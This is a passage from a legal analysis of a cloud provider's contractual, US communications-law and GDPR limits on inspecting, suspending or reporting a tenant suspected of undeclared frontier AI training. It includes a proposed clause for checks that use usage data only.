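Even with a well-founded suspicion, AWS would have to show that reading T's files was necessary to maintain or provide the service. The Customer Agreement sets that limit, and the acceptable-use policy ranks below the agreement, so it cannot loosen the limit. AWS could show necessity fairly easily if a customer's machines were attacking other customers. If T's training run caused no such disruption, AWS would have only its own records and whatever T chose to tell it.

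The provider might instead suspect that T has passed the European threshold without notifying the Commission. Microsoft's policy forbids use "in a way prohibited by law", but the AI Act requires notification and does not prohibit the training itself. A wider clause in the AWS agreement requires customers to comply with all laws that apply to their use of the services. A missed notification might breach that clause, and a serious breach would allow AWS to suspend T. The clause does not give AWS the right to search T's files for proof.

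Other clauses let the provider check who T is, which is often easier than checking what T does. AWS customers declare that neither they nor their owners are on sanctions lists, and the standard agreement bars them from reselling the service. If T had rented the cluster for a hidden third party, AWS might have grounds to act without knowing anything about the model.

The provider can ask T what it is training. None of these clauses obliges T to answer, since the duty to cooperate in Amazon's policy applies only when there is a violation. A false answer would be riskier than silence. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* (2026) reports that Google revised its terms in September to cover "Customer Malfeasance", which includes dishonesty and bad-faith dealing. In such cases, Google may charge for the full month. The revision also widened Google's grounds for suspension, so a tenant that declared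 "serving one finished model" but trained a new one might lose its service for lying, even though the training was permitted.

### Access during support work

Engineers sometimes have to see customer content to repair a fault. Microsoft promises that its staff have no standing access to customer data in its core online services. It also promises that any access they need is temporary and approved "with management oversight", which comes from Microsoft's own managers.

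If T's run kept failing, T might send a Microsoft engineer logs showing the model's number of parameters. Microsoft classes such material as "Professional Services Data", which it may use to investigate and repair the problem but not for unrelated purposes. The engineer could therefore learn the size of T's model, but the contract would prevent Microsoft from using that knowledge in a monitoring programme.

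T would have more control if it had to approve each access request and received a log of who had opened which files, and when. An engineer could not then look at files on a hunch without that access being recorded. But the log would cover only access that passed through the approval system. Power meters and network counters work outside that system, and an automated program that scanned content as part of the service might too. A court order could also require secrecy. AWS and Microsoft promise to tell customers about government demands where the law allows it, but the AWS promise does not cover access for maintenance.

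Where a standard calls for audits, Microsoft has independent firms audit its security at least once a year and shares the reports with customers. If those reports do not meet a customer's needs under data-protection law, the customer may commission a further audit at its own expense. An auditor can test whether Microsoft's controls would stop an unauthorised employee from reading T's files, but the results are weaker evidence of whether anyone read them on a particular day.

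### Suspending or ending the service

The provider has much more freedom to stop serving T than to inspect its work. AWS may suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer poses a security risk or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. AWS may also end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice, subject to any terms T has negotiated for its reservation.

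In thirty days at 40 percent utilisation, T's chips would perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, more than the European threshold. To prevent the run, a provider would need either grounds for immediate suspension or a decision before the machines started.

For T, losing its files could be worse than losing the machines. After an ordinary termination, AWS leaves the customer's content in place for 30 days and lets customers who have paid their bills retrieve it. AWS makes no such promise when it terminates for breach or at a government's request. Microsoft's addendum normally keeps data available for 90 days after a subscription ends. T would be prudent to keep copies of its model's saved states elsewhere, although this would also reduce the provider's leverage when it questions T.

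### What Tenant T could claim

If AWS opened T's files without permission, T could sue for breach of contract, but the standard terms would limit what T could recover. AWS excludes liability for lost profits, indirect losses and "the value of your content". An AI developer's main harm from a leaked model would fall under one of these exclusions.

Any remaining claim is capped at what the customer paid for the relevant service in the 12 months before the liability arose. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, T's whole reservation would cost about $71 million. The cap would be about $24 million if the breach came after T had paid for one month, and could be zero if it came before T had paid its first bill. A tenant that expects to be inspected early should therefore ask for a fixed minimum on the cap.

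The result also depends on where T has its account. A customer with an account in Germany contracts with Amazon's Luxembourg company, and the agreement's exclusions and cap then do not limit either side's liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If an AWS employee deliberately read T's files in breach of the agreement, that would probably be wilful misconduct. If T's account were in the United States, it would have no such clause, and the exclusions and cap would apply unless a statute prevented AWS from limiting its liability. Most disputes would go to arbitration under Washington State law.

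The arbitrator could order AWS to stop the inspection, and T could ask a court to stop any misuse of its intellectual property. T could also end the contract at any time without giving a reason, so the dispute would be over whether it still had to pay for the rest of its reservation. All of these remedies require T to find out what happened, so a log of access may be worth more to it than a higher cap.

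### A clause for checks without content

A provider that wants to identify frontier training could ask for permission to do so openly, and confine itself to usage data. A workable clause might provide that:

1. The provider may use the number and type of chips, machine hours, power draw, network volumes and any hardware counters it can read from its own systems to estimate the tenant's total computation and to distinguish training from other work.
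2. It will not open content for this purpose, and will treat file names and job names as content.
3. The checks apply only to reservations that could reach 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation.
4. A tenant above that level states in writing whether it is training a general-purpose model, and how much computation it expects to use, including work done with other providers.
5. If the readings contradict the statement, the provider shows them to the tenant and gives it ten working days to explain. The tenant may choose to have an independent auditor examine the content and report only whether the statement is correct.
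6. If the tenant refuses to answer, the provider may suspend or end the service, but may not open the files.
7. The provider discloses the result only where the law requires it, tells the tenant unless the law forbids that, and deletes detailed readings after a fixed period.
8. The clause prevails over product terms and policies, while existing exceptions for faults, security attacks and binding orders remain in force.

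T's reservation would qualify. The limit to measurable quantities follows Lu's distinction between objective figures, such as processing power and training time, and judgements about what a model could do. She also treats customers' consent through terms of service as depending on how specific and clear those terms are. That is a reason to put the permission in the signed contract rather than in a policy the provider can rewrite.

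T could fairly object that the readings might help a competitor. AWS and its customers each reserve the right to build products that compete with the other's, and a detailed power record could show how long T's runs last and how often they fail. T would want a separate compliance team to hold the data and keep it from the provider's model developers. It would also object to declaring work done elsewhere, because a government could later demand the declaration. T would insist on the ten days before any suspension because the classifiers make mistakes.

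If the provider used an outside firm for the checks, T might want the right to veto that firm. Microsoft's addendum already offers something close to a veto over AI suppliers that would have access to customer data. PPC Land reports that customers get 30 days' notice of such a supplier and can disable its use until at least six months after the notice. The clause would have to extend that right to cover suppliers with access to usage data.

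The provider has its own reasons to hesitate over the clause. The standard AWS agreement already lets it analyse machine readings without promising anything about them, so the clause would limit its freedom. The clause would also create written estimates that a regulator could use to show what the provider knew. Large customers might prefer a competitor that asked no questions. The ten-day wait for an explanation is also a problem, because a cluster like T's could complete more than half of a 10^25 FLOP run in that time. The provider could reduce that problem by requiring the declaration before it hands over the machines.

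## When US communications law lets a provider look and tell

Even if its contract let the provider open Tenant T's files, US communications law could still restrict how it did so and whom it told about the results. Congress wrote most of the relevant rules in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, when businesses were beginning to use email and often paid outside computer centres to process their records. The 1986 act amended the Wiretap Act, which protects communications in transit, and created the Stored Communications Act (SCA), which protects communications that a service is storing.

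Which statute applies to T's model can change within seconds. The Wiretap Act applies while T's chips exchange intermediate results across the provider's network, if those results are communications at all. Once T saves the model to a disk, the SCA applies instead.

*United States v. Councilman*, a Massachusetts case, shows why the difference matters. A rare-book listing company gave dealers email accounts, and prosecutors alleged that one of its executives had staff copy Amazon's messages to the dealers before delivery. In 2005 a federal appeals court allowed Wiretap Act charges to proceed, even though the messages were in a computer's temporary storage when they were copied. If the company had read the messages after delivery, in the dealers' mailboxes, it would probably have had a defence under the SCA.

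### Looking at stored data

Section 2701 of the Stored Communications Act (SCA) makes it a crime to break into a communication service and obtain stored messages. A first offence carries up to five years in prison if the offender acted for commercial advantage, and usually up to one year otherwise. But section 2701(c)(1) exempts conduct authorised by the service provider.

The exemption does not require a search to be necessary or to serve a particular purpose. In *Fraser v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance* (2003), a federal appeals court applied it literally to an insurer that had searched an agent's email on its own server. A cloud provider whose management approved a search of T's stored files could make the same argument, but an engineer who read them out of curiosity could not, because the provider would not have authorised the search.

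The exemption is less certain if T runs its own communication service, such as a chat server for its staff on one of the rented machines. T would then provide the chat service, and the cloud company would only own the hardware underneath. Searching every disk in the cluster could therefore carry more legal risk than opening a single training script.

The exemption also applies only to section 2701, so T could still sue for breach of contract and might have claims under computer-misuse or trade-secret law.

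### Microsoft's search of a Hotmail account

Microsoft used this freedom to look in 2012, when it was trying to find out who had leaked unreleased Windows software to a French blogger. The blogger used Hotmail, Microsoft's own email service, so Microsoft searched the mailbox without a court order. The search led it to an employee, and it later took the evidence to the FBI. The public learned of the search in March 2014, when prosecutors charged the employee.

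Microsoft responded to the criticism by saying that its terms of service permitted the search and that courts do not issue orders for a company to search itself. It promised to have a former federal judge review the evidence before any similar search. About a week later, Brad Smith, then its general counsel, announced that Microsoft would no longer inspect customers' private content when it suspected them of trafficking in property stolen from Microsoft, and would instead refer such cases to law enforcement.

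Section 2701(c)(1) still permits a search of this kind. Microsoft's promise was about stolen property, so it did not settle what the company would do about an undeclared training run.

Microsoft needed a separate legal basis to give the evidence to the FBI, because section 2701(c)(1) covers access, not disclosure. It could rely on an exception for protecting the provider's own property. T's provider could not use that exception merely because T was training a large model, since T would have taken nothing from the provider.

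### Copying data in transit

The Wiretap Act gives a provider less freedom. It forbids anyone from intercepting a communication, which means using a device to acquire its contents. Violators face up to five years in prison, and victims can also sue.

Under the provider exception in section 2511(2)(a)(i), employees and agents of a communication service may intercept messages in the normal course of their work if this is a "necessary incident" to providing the service or protecting the provider's rights or property. The exception would cover an engineer who captured packets to find out why T's run kept stalling, but probably not one who captured the same packets to find out whether T was training a frontier model, since the service does not depend on the answer.

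The exception also prohibits a provider of *wire* communication service to the public from using "service observing or random monitoring" except for mechanical or quality checks. In this statute, wire communications are those that carry a human voice. The limit was written for telephone companies and could apply to a cloud company's telephone products, but by its terms it does not apply to data travelling between T's servers. A provider that sampled every tenant's data traffic would still have to show that the sampling was necessary to run or protect the service.

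Providers can also argue that their equipment is not a "device", because the definition excludes equipment that a communication service uses in the ordinary course of its business. Courts have disagreed about how much this excludes. In 2013 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss claims that Google had unlawfully scanned Gmail messages to target advertising. She held that the exclusion applied only if the scanning helped deliver the messages or was incidental to delivering them. Another judge in the same district read the exclusion more broadly that year. A provider that based a monitoring programme on the broader reading would be taking a considerable risk.

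Measuring the volume of T's traffic avoids most of these problems, because the Act defines contents as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, and a count of bytes reveals none of these. A separate federal law restricts recording which machines contact one another, but a provider may do so to operate, maintain, test or protect the service, or with the user's consent. A provider that already keeps such records to run its network could ask for T's consent before using them to look for frontier training.

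T's consent would also allow the provider to intercept content, because federal law generally requires only one party to a communication to consent, and T controls the machines at both ends. If T were serving a chatbot, the provider would also have to check state laws that require every party's consent.

### Whether T's files and chip traffic are communications

The statutory definition of a communication covers any transfer of "signs, signals, writing, images, sounds, data, or intelligence of any nature" over an electronic system that affects interstate or foreign commerce. It does not require a human reader, so it can include the transfer of a training dataset, even though people do not usually call that a communication.

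The SCA's rule on remote processing strengthens the case for including T's files. It covers communications that a service receives electronically from a customer and those it creates by computer processing of what it received. T uploads its training script and text, and the chips process them to produce the weights, so all three appear to qualify. If the rule excluded files that customers sent only for storage or processing, it would protect very little.

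How the data reached the provider could still matter. If T shipped its dataset on physical disks, the provider would not have received it by electronic transmission. If T's rented machines collected text from websites, the text would have come from those websites rather than from T, even though T requested it. A court might well treat both as T's data anyway, but a provider should not assume that every file in the cluster has the same protection.

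Traffic between chips is harder to classify. The results that T's chips exchange during training are data, but the provider could argue that T is running one large computer, with the network as its internal wiring. In *United States v. Ropp* (2004), a federal court in California held that signals travelling from a keyboard to a computer were not electronic communications, because that short connection did not affect interstate commerce. Other courts have criticised the reasoning. A network that connects 16,384 rented chips also has a much clearer link to commerce than a keyboard cable, so it is safer to treat the traffic as protected.

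### What kind of service infrastructure rental is

The SCA has separate rules for two kinds of service. The California Court of Appeal sets out both definitions in *Snap, Inc. v. The Superior Court of San Diego County* (2024). An *electronic communication service* lets users send or receive communications. A *remote computing service* offers the public computer storage or processing through an electronic communications system.

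Infrastructure as a service closely matches the second definition, since T pays for processing and storage that it reaches over a network. The provider is arguably also a communication service, because it connects T's machines to the internet and to each other. A company can be both, because the classification depends on what it does with a particular communication. For example, a cloud provider might be a communication service when it delivers email and a remote computing service when it stores T's training data.

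T's files fit poorly under the rules for communication services, which protect only content in "electronic storage". That term covers temporary storage on the way to a recipient and storage for backup. T's training text is stored for the chips to use and is not on its way to a recipient. The copies of the model that T saves so it can restart after a fault probably don't qualify as backups under the statute, although an engineer would call them that, because the statute refers to backup copies that a service makes of the communications it handles.

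Some arrangements might fall outside both categories, because the ban on disclosure applies only to services offered "to the public". In *Andersen Consulting v. UOP* (1998), a federal court in Illinois held that a company did not become a public provider by giving a consulting firm access to its internal email. A provider might make a similar argument if it rented an AI developer a data centre built only for that developer's use. T rents from a company that sells to anyone who can pay, so that company would struggle to argue that its service was not public.

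Falling outside both categories would not necessarily help a provider. The SCA would then not stop it from disclosing T's files, though the contract still might. But the Wiretap Act bans interception by anyone, and its provider exception covers only communication services. A company that successfully denied being one would lose that exception and need T's consent or another defence before capturing any content from the network.

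### Telling anyone about content

Section 2702 forbids a remote computing service from knowingly divulging protected content to "any person or entity", including a regulator, a journalist or a competing cloud company. A provider that read T's settings and reported only that the model had 400 billion parameters would still disclose information about the substance of T's files. The Wiretap Act has a similar ban for content in transit.

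The exceptions listed in the United States Code are fairly narrow:

- **Consent.** For remote computing, the subscriber's consent is enough, so T can authorise disclosure itself.
- **Running or protecting the service.** The provider may disclose what is necessary to provide the service or to protect its own rights or property.
- **Emergency.** It may tell a government body if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.
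- **Crime found by accident.** It may tell a law-enforcement agency about content that it obtained inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime.
- **Legal process.** It may comply with a warrant or another order that the statute recognises.

(Other exceptions allow, for example, reports of child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, and disclosure under certain foreign orders.)

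T can consent in the contract. The Court of Appeal quotes a 1986 congressional report saying that a service may infer consent from rules, available to users, that spell out when it will disclose or use communications. A signed clause would be better evidence than a policy on a website, but it would have to permit the disclosure in question. A clause that allows the provider to disclose results "only where the law requires it" does not authorise a voluntary report.

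The exception for protecting property would matter if T's machines were attacking the provider's network. It refers to the property of "the provider of that service", so T's provider could not rely on it to send T's files to another cloud company that was under attack. It also does not cover a general interest in public safety.

Frontier training would rarely meet the emergency test, because a model that might be dangerous after another month of training does not obviously require disclosure without delay. The case would be much stronger if the provider found evidence that someone was using T's cluster to disable a hospital's equipment. Even then, the exception would cover communications about that emergency, not everything T had stored.

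The exception for accidental discovery might apply to an engineer who opened a log to repair a fault and found evidence of a crime. It would not help a provider that searched T's files to find out what they contained. Training a large model is also not a crime in itself.

### Telling others about usage data

The SCA treats customer records differently. Section 2702(a)(3) prohibits a provider from giving records or other information about a customer to a "governmental entity", but does not prohibit sharing them with anyone else. T's name, bills and chip-hours are almost certainly such records. Power readings probably become customer records once the provider links them to T's account.

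Somewhat oddly, under the SCA alone the provider may tell a competitor that T has reserved 16,384 chips, but may not volunteer the same fact to the US Commerce Department. The exceptions to this bar resemble those for content and include the customer's consent, protection of the provider's rights or property, emergencies and legal process.

The Act defines a governmental entity as a department or agency of the United States, a state or a local government, so the European Commission is not one. Section 2702(a)(3) therefore bars the provider from voluntarily reporting T's chip-hours to California, but not to the Commission's AI Office. European data-protection law or the contract might still prevent disclosure to the AI Office.

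Cloud companies could also exchange usage data to check whether T was splitting a run between them. Heim and colleagues' proposal to combine totals across providers would not breach this part of the SCA, as long as no government agency received T's records. The companies would still have to consider competition law and any promise to keep T's business information confidential.

A provider that reports a customer through a private clearing house could still violate the ban on knowingly disclosing customer records to the government. The ban applies to communication and remote computing services, so an ordinary association that received the records might be free to send them to a regulator, a gap that critics of the data-broker trade have long complained about. But if the provider gave the association the records on the understanding that an agency would receive them the next day, a court could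 conclude that the provider had knowingly disclosed them to the government.

A report that doesn't name tenants carries less risk. For example, the provider could publish only the number of clusters capable of 10^25 operations in 90 days. But if only three or four customers had such clusters, a regulator might easily work out which one was T.

The SCA's ban on disclosure has no general exception for records that a regulation requires a provider to disclose. An agency that wanted routine reports from cloud companies would therefore need customers' consent, legal process that the SCA recognises, or clear authority from Congress to override the ban. A state legislature would find this harder, because it cannot authorise what a federal statute forbids.

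### The Pina ruling

The law protects remotely processed content only if the service holds it "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" and has no authority to open it to provide any other service. Most cloud contracts are written as if they met both conditions. The 2024 California ruling suggests how a provider could fail to meet them.

Adrian Pina was awaiting trial for the murder of his brother, Samuel. His lawyers believed that Samuel's social media accounts might contain evidence of violent behaviour, so they subpoenaed two years of posts, messages and other material from Snap, which operates Snapchat, and Meta, which operates Facebook and Instagram. Snap offered basic subscriber information and argued that the SCA prohibited it from supplying the rest. Both companies acknowledged that they would have complied with a valid search warrant for the same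 information.

The California Supreme Court had left the central question open in *Facebook v. Superior Court*, a similar case in 2020. In a separate opinion, then Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye suggested that a company might lose the SCA's protection if its business model depended on analysing users' messages.

The California Court of Appeal adopted that argument. Because Snap's terms allowed it to review content "at any time and for any reason", and both companies used content for their own business purposes, the court concluded that they were not holding messages solely to store or process them for users. It applied similar reasoning to the rules for communication services, holding that content kept for delivery or backup lost its protection if the company also kept it for its own profit.

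Snap argued that the word "solely" mattered only when the user had not permitted the company to open content for other reasons. The court said this reading made little sense, because users who let a company exploit their messages do not have the expectation of privacy that Congress meant to protect.

The court ordered Snap and Meta to give Samuel's messages to the trial judge, who would decide whether the defence should receive them. It added that contracts still govern how companies use customers' information, and that other laws still generally require the police to get a warrant. It also remarked that companies the SCA does not cover can voluntarily report wrongdoing to the authorities, an option that would be useful to a provider looking for undeclared training runs.

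Companies and civil-liberties groups objected to the ruling. Snap's *Petition for Review* argues that it conflicts with decisions of two federal appeals courts, and that content in electronic storage remains protected even if a company also uses it for another purpose. EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that people reasonably expect providers not to disclose their communications, even though providers can access them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025), wants stored communications to stay protected when businesses can open them for legitimate purposes. Yamada reports in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in a California Case With Global Privacy Implications* that the Wikimedia Foundation and organisations from several countries also asked the Supreme Court to reject the new reading.

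Pina's lawyers answered that Snap and Meta had misread the SCA, telling the Supreme Court that it does not shield the companies from subpoenas for the victim's posts, according to MLex's *Snap, Meta can't shield information because it's digital* (2025). The ACLU of Northern California's *Request for Depublication* (2024) recognised that defendants' rights were at stake as well as privacy. It asked the Supreme Court to remove the ruling from the published reports, which would have stopped other litigants from relying on it.

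Snap's objection seems stronger for messaging services than for cloud computing. The definition of electronic storage covers backup copies and does not contain the word "solely", so a company could keep a backup and also analyse it. The remote computing clause does contain that word, and it expressly mentions authority to open content for other services. A Supreme Court decision in Snap's favour on messages might therefore leave T's provider with the same problem.

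The California Supreme Court (2026) still listed the case as pending on 31 July 2026. According to GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, the court agreed to hear it on 18 September 2024, and the parties completed the main briefs on 24 January 2025. Until the court decides, other California courts may find the appeal ruling persuasive but do not have to follow it. Federal courts will not have to follow either California court's reading of a federal statute.

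### Whether an inspection clause could cost T its protection

A clause that covers only usage data should not affect the protection of T's files, because it would not authorise the provider to open them. A promise not to open content would help T further, as evidence that the provider held the files only to store and process them.

A clause that let the provider read training scripts would be riskier. The provider could argue that checking compliance is not a "service", so permission to check does not breach the statutory condition. But the Court of Appeal's reasoning extends to companies that use content for their own purposes, and a court that followed it might decide that a provider does this when it searches T's files to protect itself from regulators.

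Presenting the inspection as something T ordered might make matters worse. An instruction from T would help under Microsoft's addendum, but it would also make verification look like an additional service. The SCA withdraws protection when a provider is allowed to open content for "any services other than storage or computer processing".

An independent auditor would reduce the problem, as long as T chose and instructed the auditor, who would then be acting for T. If the provider hired the auditor, a court might treat the auditor's access as the provider's own.

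Suppose a group of authors sued T for training on their books. While the SCA applies, the provider can refuse a civil subpoena for T's stored dataset, and the authors have to seek it from T. Without that protection, they could also seek it from the provider, which might have less reason than T to resist. A court could still limit the request or require confidentiality.

T might still have some protection against voluntary reports to the government. The SCA's ban on disclosing customer information to a government agency excludes only content that the Act's other bans already cover. If an inspection clause removed T's files from those other bans, T could argue that the files had become "other information" about a customer, so the provider still could not volunteer them to an agency. This argument fits the wording, but the Court of Appeal's remark about voluntary reporting weighs against it.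 Both sides would be safer relying on a contract that states which disclosures T permits.

### The position for Tenant T

The table assumes that T rents infrastructure, has not consented to monitoring or disclosure, and is not causing a fault, an attack or an emergency. It also assumes that no government has used legal process. It covers only US communications law, so the contract or another law may forbid something the table shows as permitted.

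| Provider's act | Content: code, training data, weights | Usage data: chip-hours, power, traffic volumes |
|---|---|---|
| Look at stored data | Probably yes, under section 2701(c)(1); less certain for messages on a service that T runs | Yes |
| Look at data in transit | No, if the only purpose is to identify frontier training | Yes for volumes; for records of which machines connect, if kept to operate or protect the service |
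| Tell a US regulator | No | No |
| Tell a European regulator | No | Yes |
| Tell another provider | No | Yes, but not as a way of passing the records to a US agency |

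## When European data-protection law allows inspection

Because Tenant T has staff in Germany, European data-protection law also limits what the provider can do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Regulation (EU) 2016/679, has applied since May 2018. It protects information about people, not companies, so it restricts what the provider may do with an engineer's login record but not with the record of T's chip-hours.

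The GDPR applies to an American provider that handles the data as part of the activities of an office in the EU, such as a European subsidiary that signed T's contract. It also applies to a company with no European office that monitors the behaviour of people in the EU. Tracking when German engineers log in, to infer what they are training, could well count as such monitoring.

### Which signals about T are personal data

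Article 4(1) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The provider's duties for such data depend on whether it is a *controller*, which decides why and how to use the data, or a *processor*, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. The same provider can be a controller for some of T's data and a processor for the rest.

| Signal | Whom it concerns | Provider's usual role |
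|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours, power draw and traffic volumes for the whole cluster | T as a company | None, because the GDPR does not apply |
| Administrators' names, login times and internet addresses | T's engineers | Controller, for billing and account security |
| Support messages | The engineers who wrote them | Mostly processor |
| File and job names | Sometimes an engineer, as in "anna-test-7" | Processor |
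| Training data and prompts | Anyone whose words or details they contain | Processor |
| Model weights | Possibly people in the training data | Processor |

The last row is uncertain because some models can reproduce parts of their training data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous.

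Usage data can also become personal if the provider records it in enough detail. T's daily power total contains no information about any individual, but a minute-by-minute record combined with the login history could show that a particular engineer started a job at two in the morning, which would make it personal data about her.

### Data that identify people only to some holders

The provider might try to avoid the GDPR by replacing each engineer's name with a code such as "user-017". In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's highest court ruled on whether such coded data are still personal data. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It gave some of the comments, in coded form, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people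 complained that the SRB had not told them it would share their comments.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them. A lower court annulled his decision, but the Court of Justice of the EU set that judgment aside and sent the case back. The Court held in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that coded data are not always personal data for everyone. If coding prevents a recipient from identifying the people concerned, the data may fall outside the law for that recipient. The case concerned the regulation for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data in the same words, as Baker Botts points out in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

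T's provider would gain little from this by replacing names with codes in its own records. It keeps the account list that links "user-017" to a name, so the login history remains personal data even if it goes to a separate compliance team in the same company. The history might not be personal data for an independent auditor without the list. The provider would have to consider what else the auditor could use, since Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that the test covers all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person.

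The provider would still have to tell T's engineers that it was passing on their data, even if the auditor could not identify anyone, because the court held that the duty to inform people depends on whether the controller can identify them when it collects the data. The court also held that people's opinions are necessarily information about them. An engineer's support message saying she thinks the training run has gone wrong is therefore personal data, even though it is about a machine.

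The position is stricter for processors. In July 2026 the EDPB published draft guidelines under which data is personal for a processor if the controller can identify the people in it (Mondaq, *Privacy Corner*, 2026). If T coded the names in its dataset and kept the key, the dataset would still be personal data for the provider. *Privacy Corner* describes the reasoning as hard to follow, because the same file could be anonymous for an independent company that received it. The consultation ran until 30 October, so the final text may differ. For now, a provider would be unwise to rely on a clause that lets it use "anonymised customer data" for its own checks.

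### Proposed changes to the definition

The European Commission has proposed adding its own version of the court's approach to the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from November 2025, would change Article 4(1) so that information is not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the individual by means it is reasonably likely to use. According to National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026), the information would still not be personal data for that organisation even if a later recipient could identify the person.

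Under that addition, if T's provider sent coded logs to an auditor who then gave them to an agency that could match the codes to names, the auditor could claim never to have held personal data. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change, saying it went beyond the court's rulings and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states also opposed it. The position they agreed in the Council on 21 October 2026 keeps the existing definition. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the position adds an Article 25a on when coded data are personal, which reflects *EDPS v SRB* and the draft guidelines.

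Commentators disagree about how much the Council's version would change. Rijo (2026) calls the result a "relative definition" in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. The privacy group noyb believes that user IDs and internet addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). T's provider could still match most of its user IDs to names, so the dispute matters more for companies that might receive the IDs from it.

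None of this is law, so the provider has to plan under the existing definition. When Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) appeared on 24 November, negotiations still depended on the European Parliament adopting a position.

### The duty to follow T's instructions

T decides what to do with its training data, so T is usually the controller and the provider is its processor. Article 28 requires a contract under which the processor handles personal data only on the controller's documented instructions. Article 29 applies the same rule to anyone working under the processor's authority, including the engineer who repairs T's machines.

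Both articles make an exception where EU or member-state law requires the processor to do something else. Under Article 28, the provider must then tell T about the requirement before it starts processing, unless that law forbids this on important grounds of public interest. Under this exception, a German statute could therefore override T's instructions, but an American one could not.

Suppose the provider opened T's dataset to count its tokens. T had told it only to store the text and supply it to the chips, so the provider would be counting them for its own purpose. Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks the rules by deciding the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing.

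Being treated as a controller is a penalty for the provider and does not give it permission to inspect. The provider would need its own legal basis and would owe duties to everyone whose personal data it had opened. Regulators can fine a company that has no legal basis up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Instruction, security and legal obligation

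Article 6 of the GDPR lists six grounds for using personal data, and a company needs at least one of them for each use, as European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) explains. If T instructs the provider to run the check, the provider becomes T's processor for that check and relies on T's ground, because an instruction is not itself a ground. T could probably show a legitimate interest in proving what it is training, or a legal obligation if the AI Act required it to document the run.

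The instruction has to be genuine. If the provider drafted it, made every customer sign it and used the results for its own reports, a regulator could well conclude that the provider was setting the purpose. T's signature would not count as its engineers' consent, and employees can seldom refuse their employer freely. If T's German staff have elected a works council, T needs the council's agreement before introducing technical systems that can monitor how staff work.

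The provider can't rely on the ground for performing a contract either, because that ground covers only contracts with the person whose data are at issue, and the provider's contract is with T.

Article 32 requires controllers and processors to keep personal data secure. If T's account had been idle for a month and somebody then started jobs from an unfamiliar country, the provider could examine the login history to find out whether T's passwords had been stolen. A lawful training run is not an intrusion, so if the provider noticed during that investigation that T was training a large model, it would need another ground for using the engineers' records to investigate the training.

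Legal obligation, under Article 6(1)(c), would be the most convenient ground if a suitable law existed. If Congress ordered cloud companies to report foreign customers that train frontier models, the provider would have to obey in the United States, but the order would not satisfy this ground because Article 6(3) recognises only obligations under EU or member-state law. If foreign duties counted, any government could make the use of Europeans' data lawful in Europe by ordering a company to use it. The EU or member-state law must also pursue a public-interest aim and be proportionate to it.

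The provider could still argue that it has a legitimate interest in avoiding American penalties, but it would then have to pass the balancing test. Sending the records abroad would raise separate questions under the GDPR's transfer rules and Article 48, which limits the effect of foreign orders.

### Legitimate interests and the balancing test

Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR lets a controller use personal data if it has a defined legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people concerned do not override it. European Law Blog adds that the interest must be lawful, precisely stated and "real and present rather than speculative". The controller has to prove that it meets all of these conditions.

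"AI safety" would probably be too vague an interest for T's provider to rely on. An interest in checking the declaration T made in its contract is much more precise. A provider preparing for a reporting law that no parliament has passed could have trouble showing that its interest is real and present.

Necessity is harder to show. The provider can already estimate T's likely total, about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, from its order and machine hours without using any engineer's name. Login times might show that a team stayed up to restart a failed run, but the meters would show the restart anyway. The provider needs the name of somebody at T to ask for an explanation, and it could easily justify using that.

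When a regulator weighs the interests, it considers what people could reasonably expect. T's engineers presumably expect the provider to record their logins to keep the account safe. They would be more surprised if it used the same records to work out what their employer was researching. The people whose posts and photographs are in T's training data have probably never heard of the provider.

A report to the authorities would raise a further problem. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a private company could not, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in collecting data to help the police prevent and detect crime when that purpose was unrelated to its business. Training a model is not a crime, but the reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to a provider that collects engineers' data in case a regulator finds the data useful.

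Article 9 makes opening the training data even harder. It generally forbids the use of information about health, religion, political opinions and similar matters, and legitimate interests are not among its exceptions. A large collection of web text will almost certainly contain such information. In the *Meta* case, the court also held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban unless an exception applies. T has to solve this problem for its own training, but any solution would not automatically cover a second company with a different purpose.

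The Digital Omnibus could give providers a new argument for inspecting customer data. It contains an article on legitimate interests in developing and operating AI systems (88c in the Commission's numbering, 88 *bis* in the Council's). A provider that ran an AI classifier over its customers' login records might argue that it was operating an AI system. According to European Law Blog, the article would keep the three conditions but partly decide in advance whether they are met. The Paypers reports that noyb goes further, saying the article would presume that AI companies' interests prevail.

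### Using old records for a new purpose

The provider collected T's login records to run and protect its service. Article 6(4) allows a controller to use data for another purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one. The controller has to consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the people concerned, and any safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

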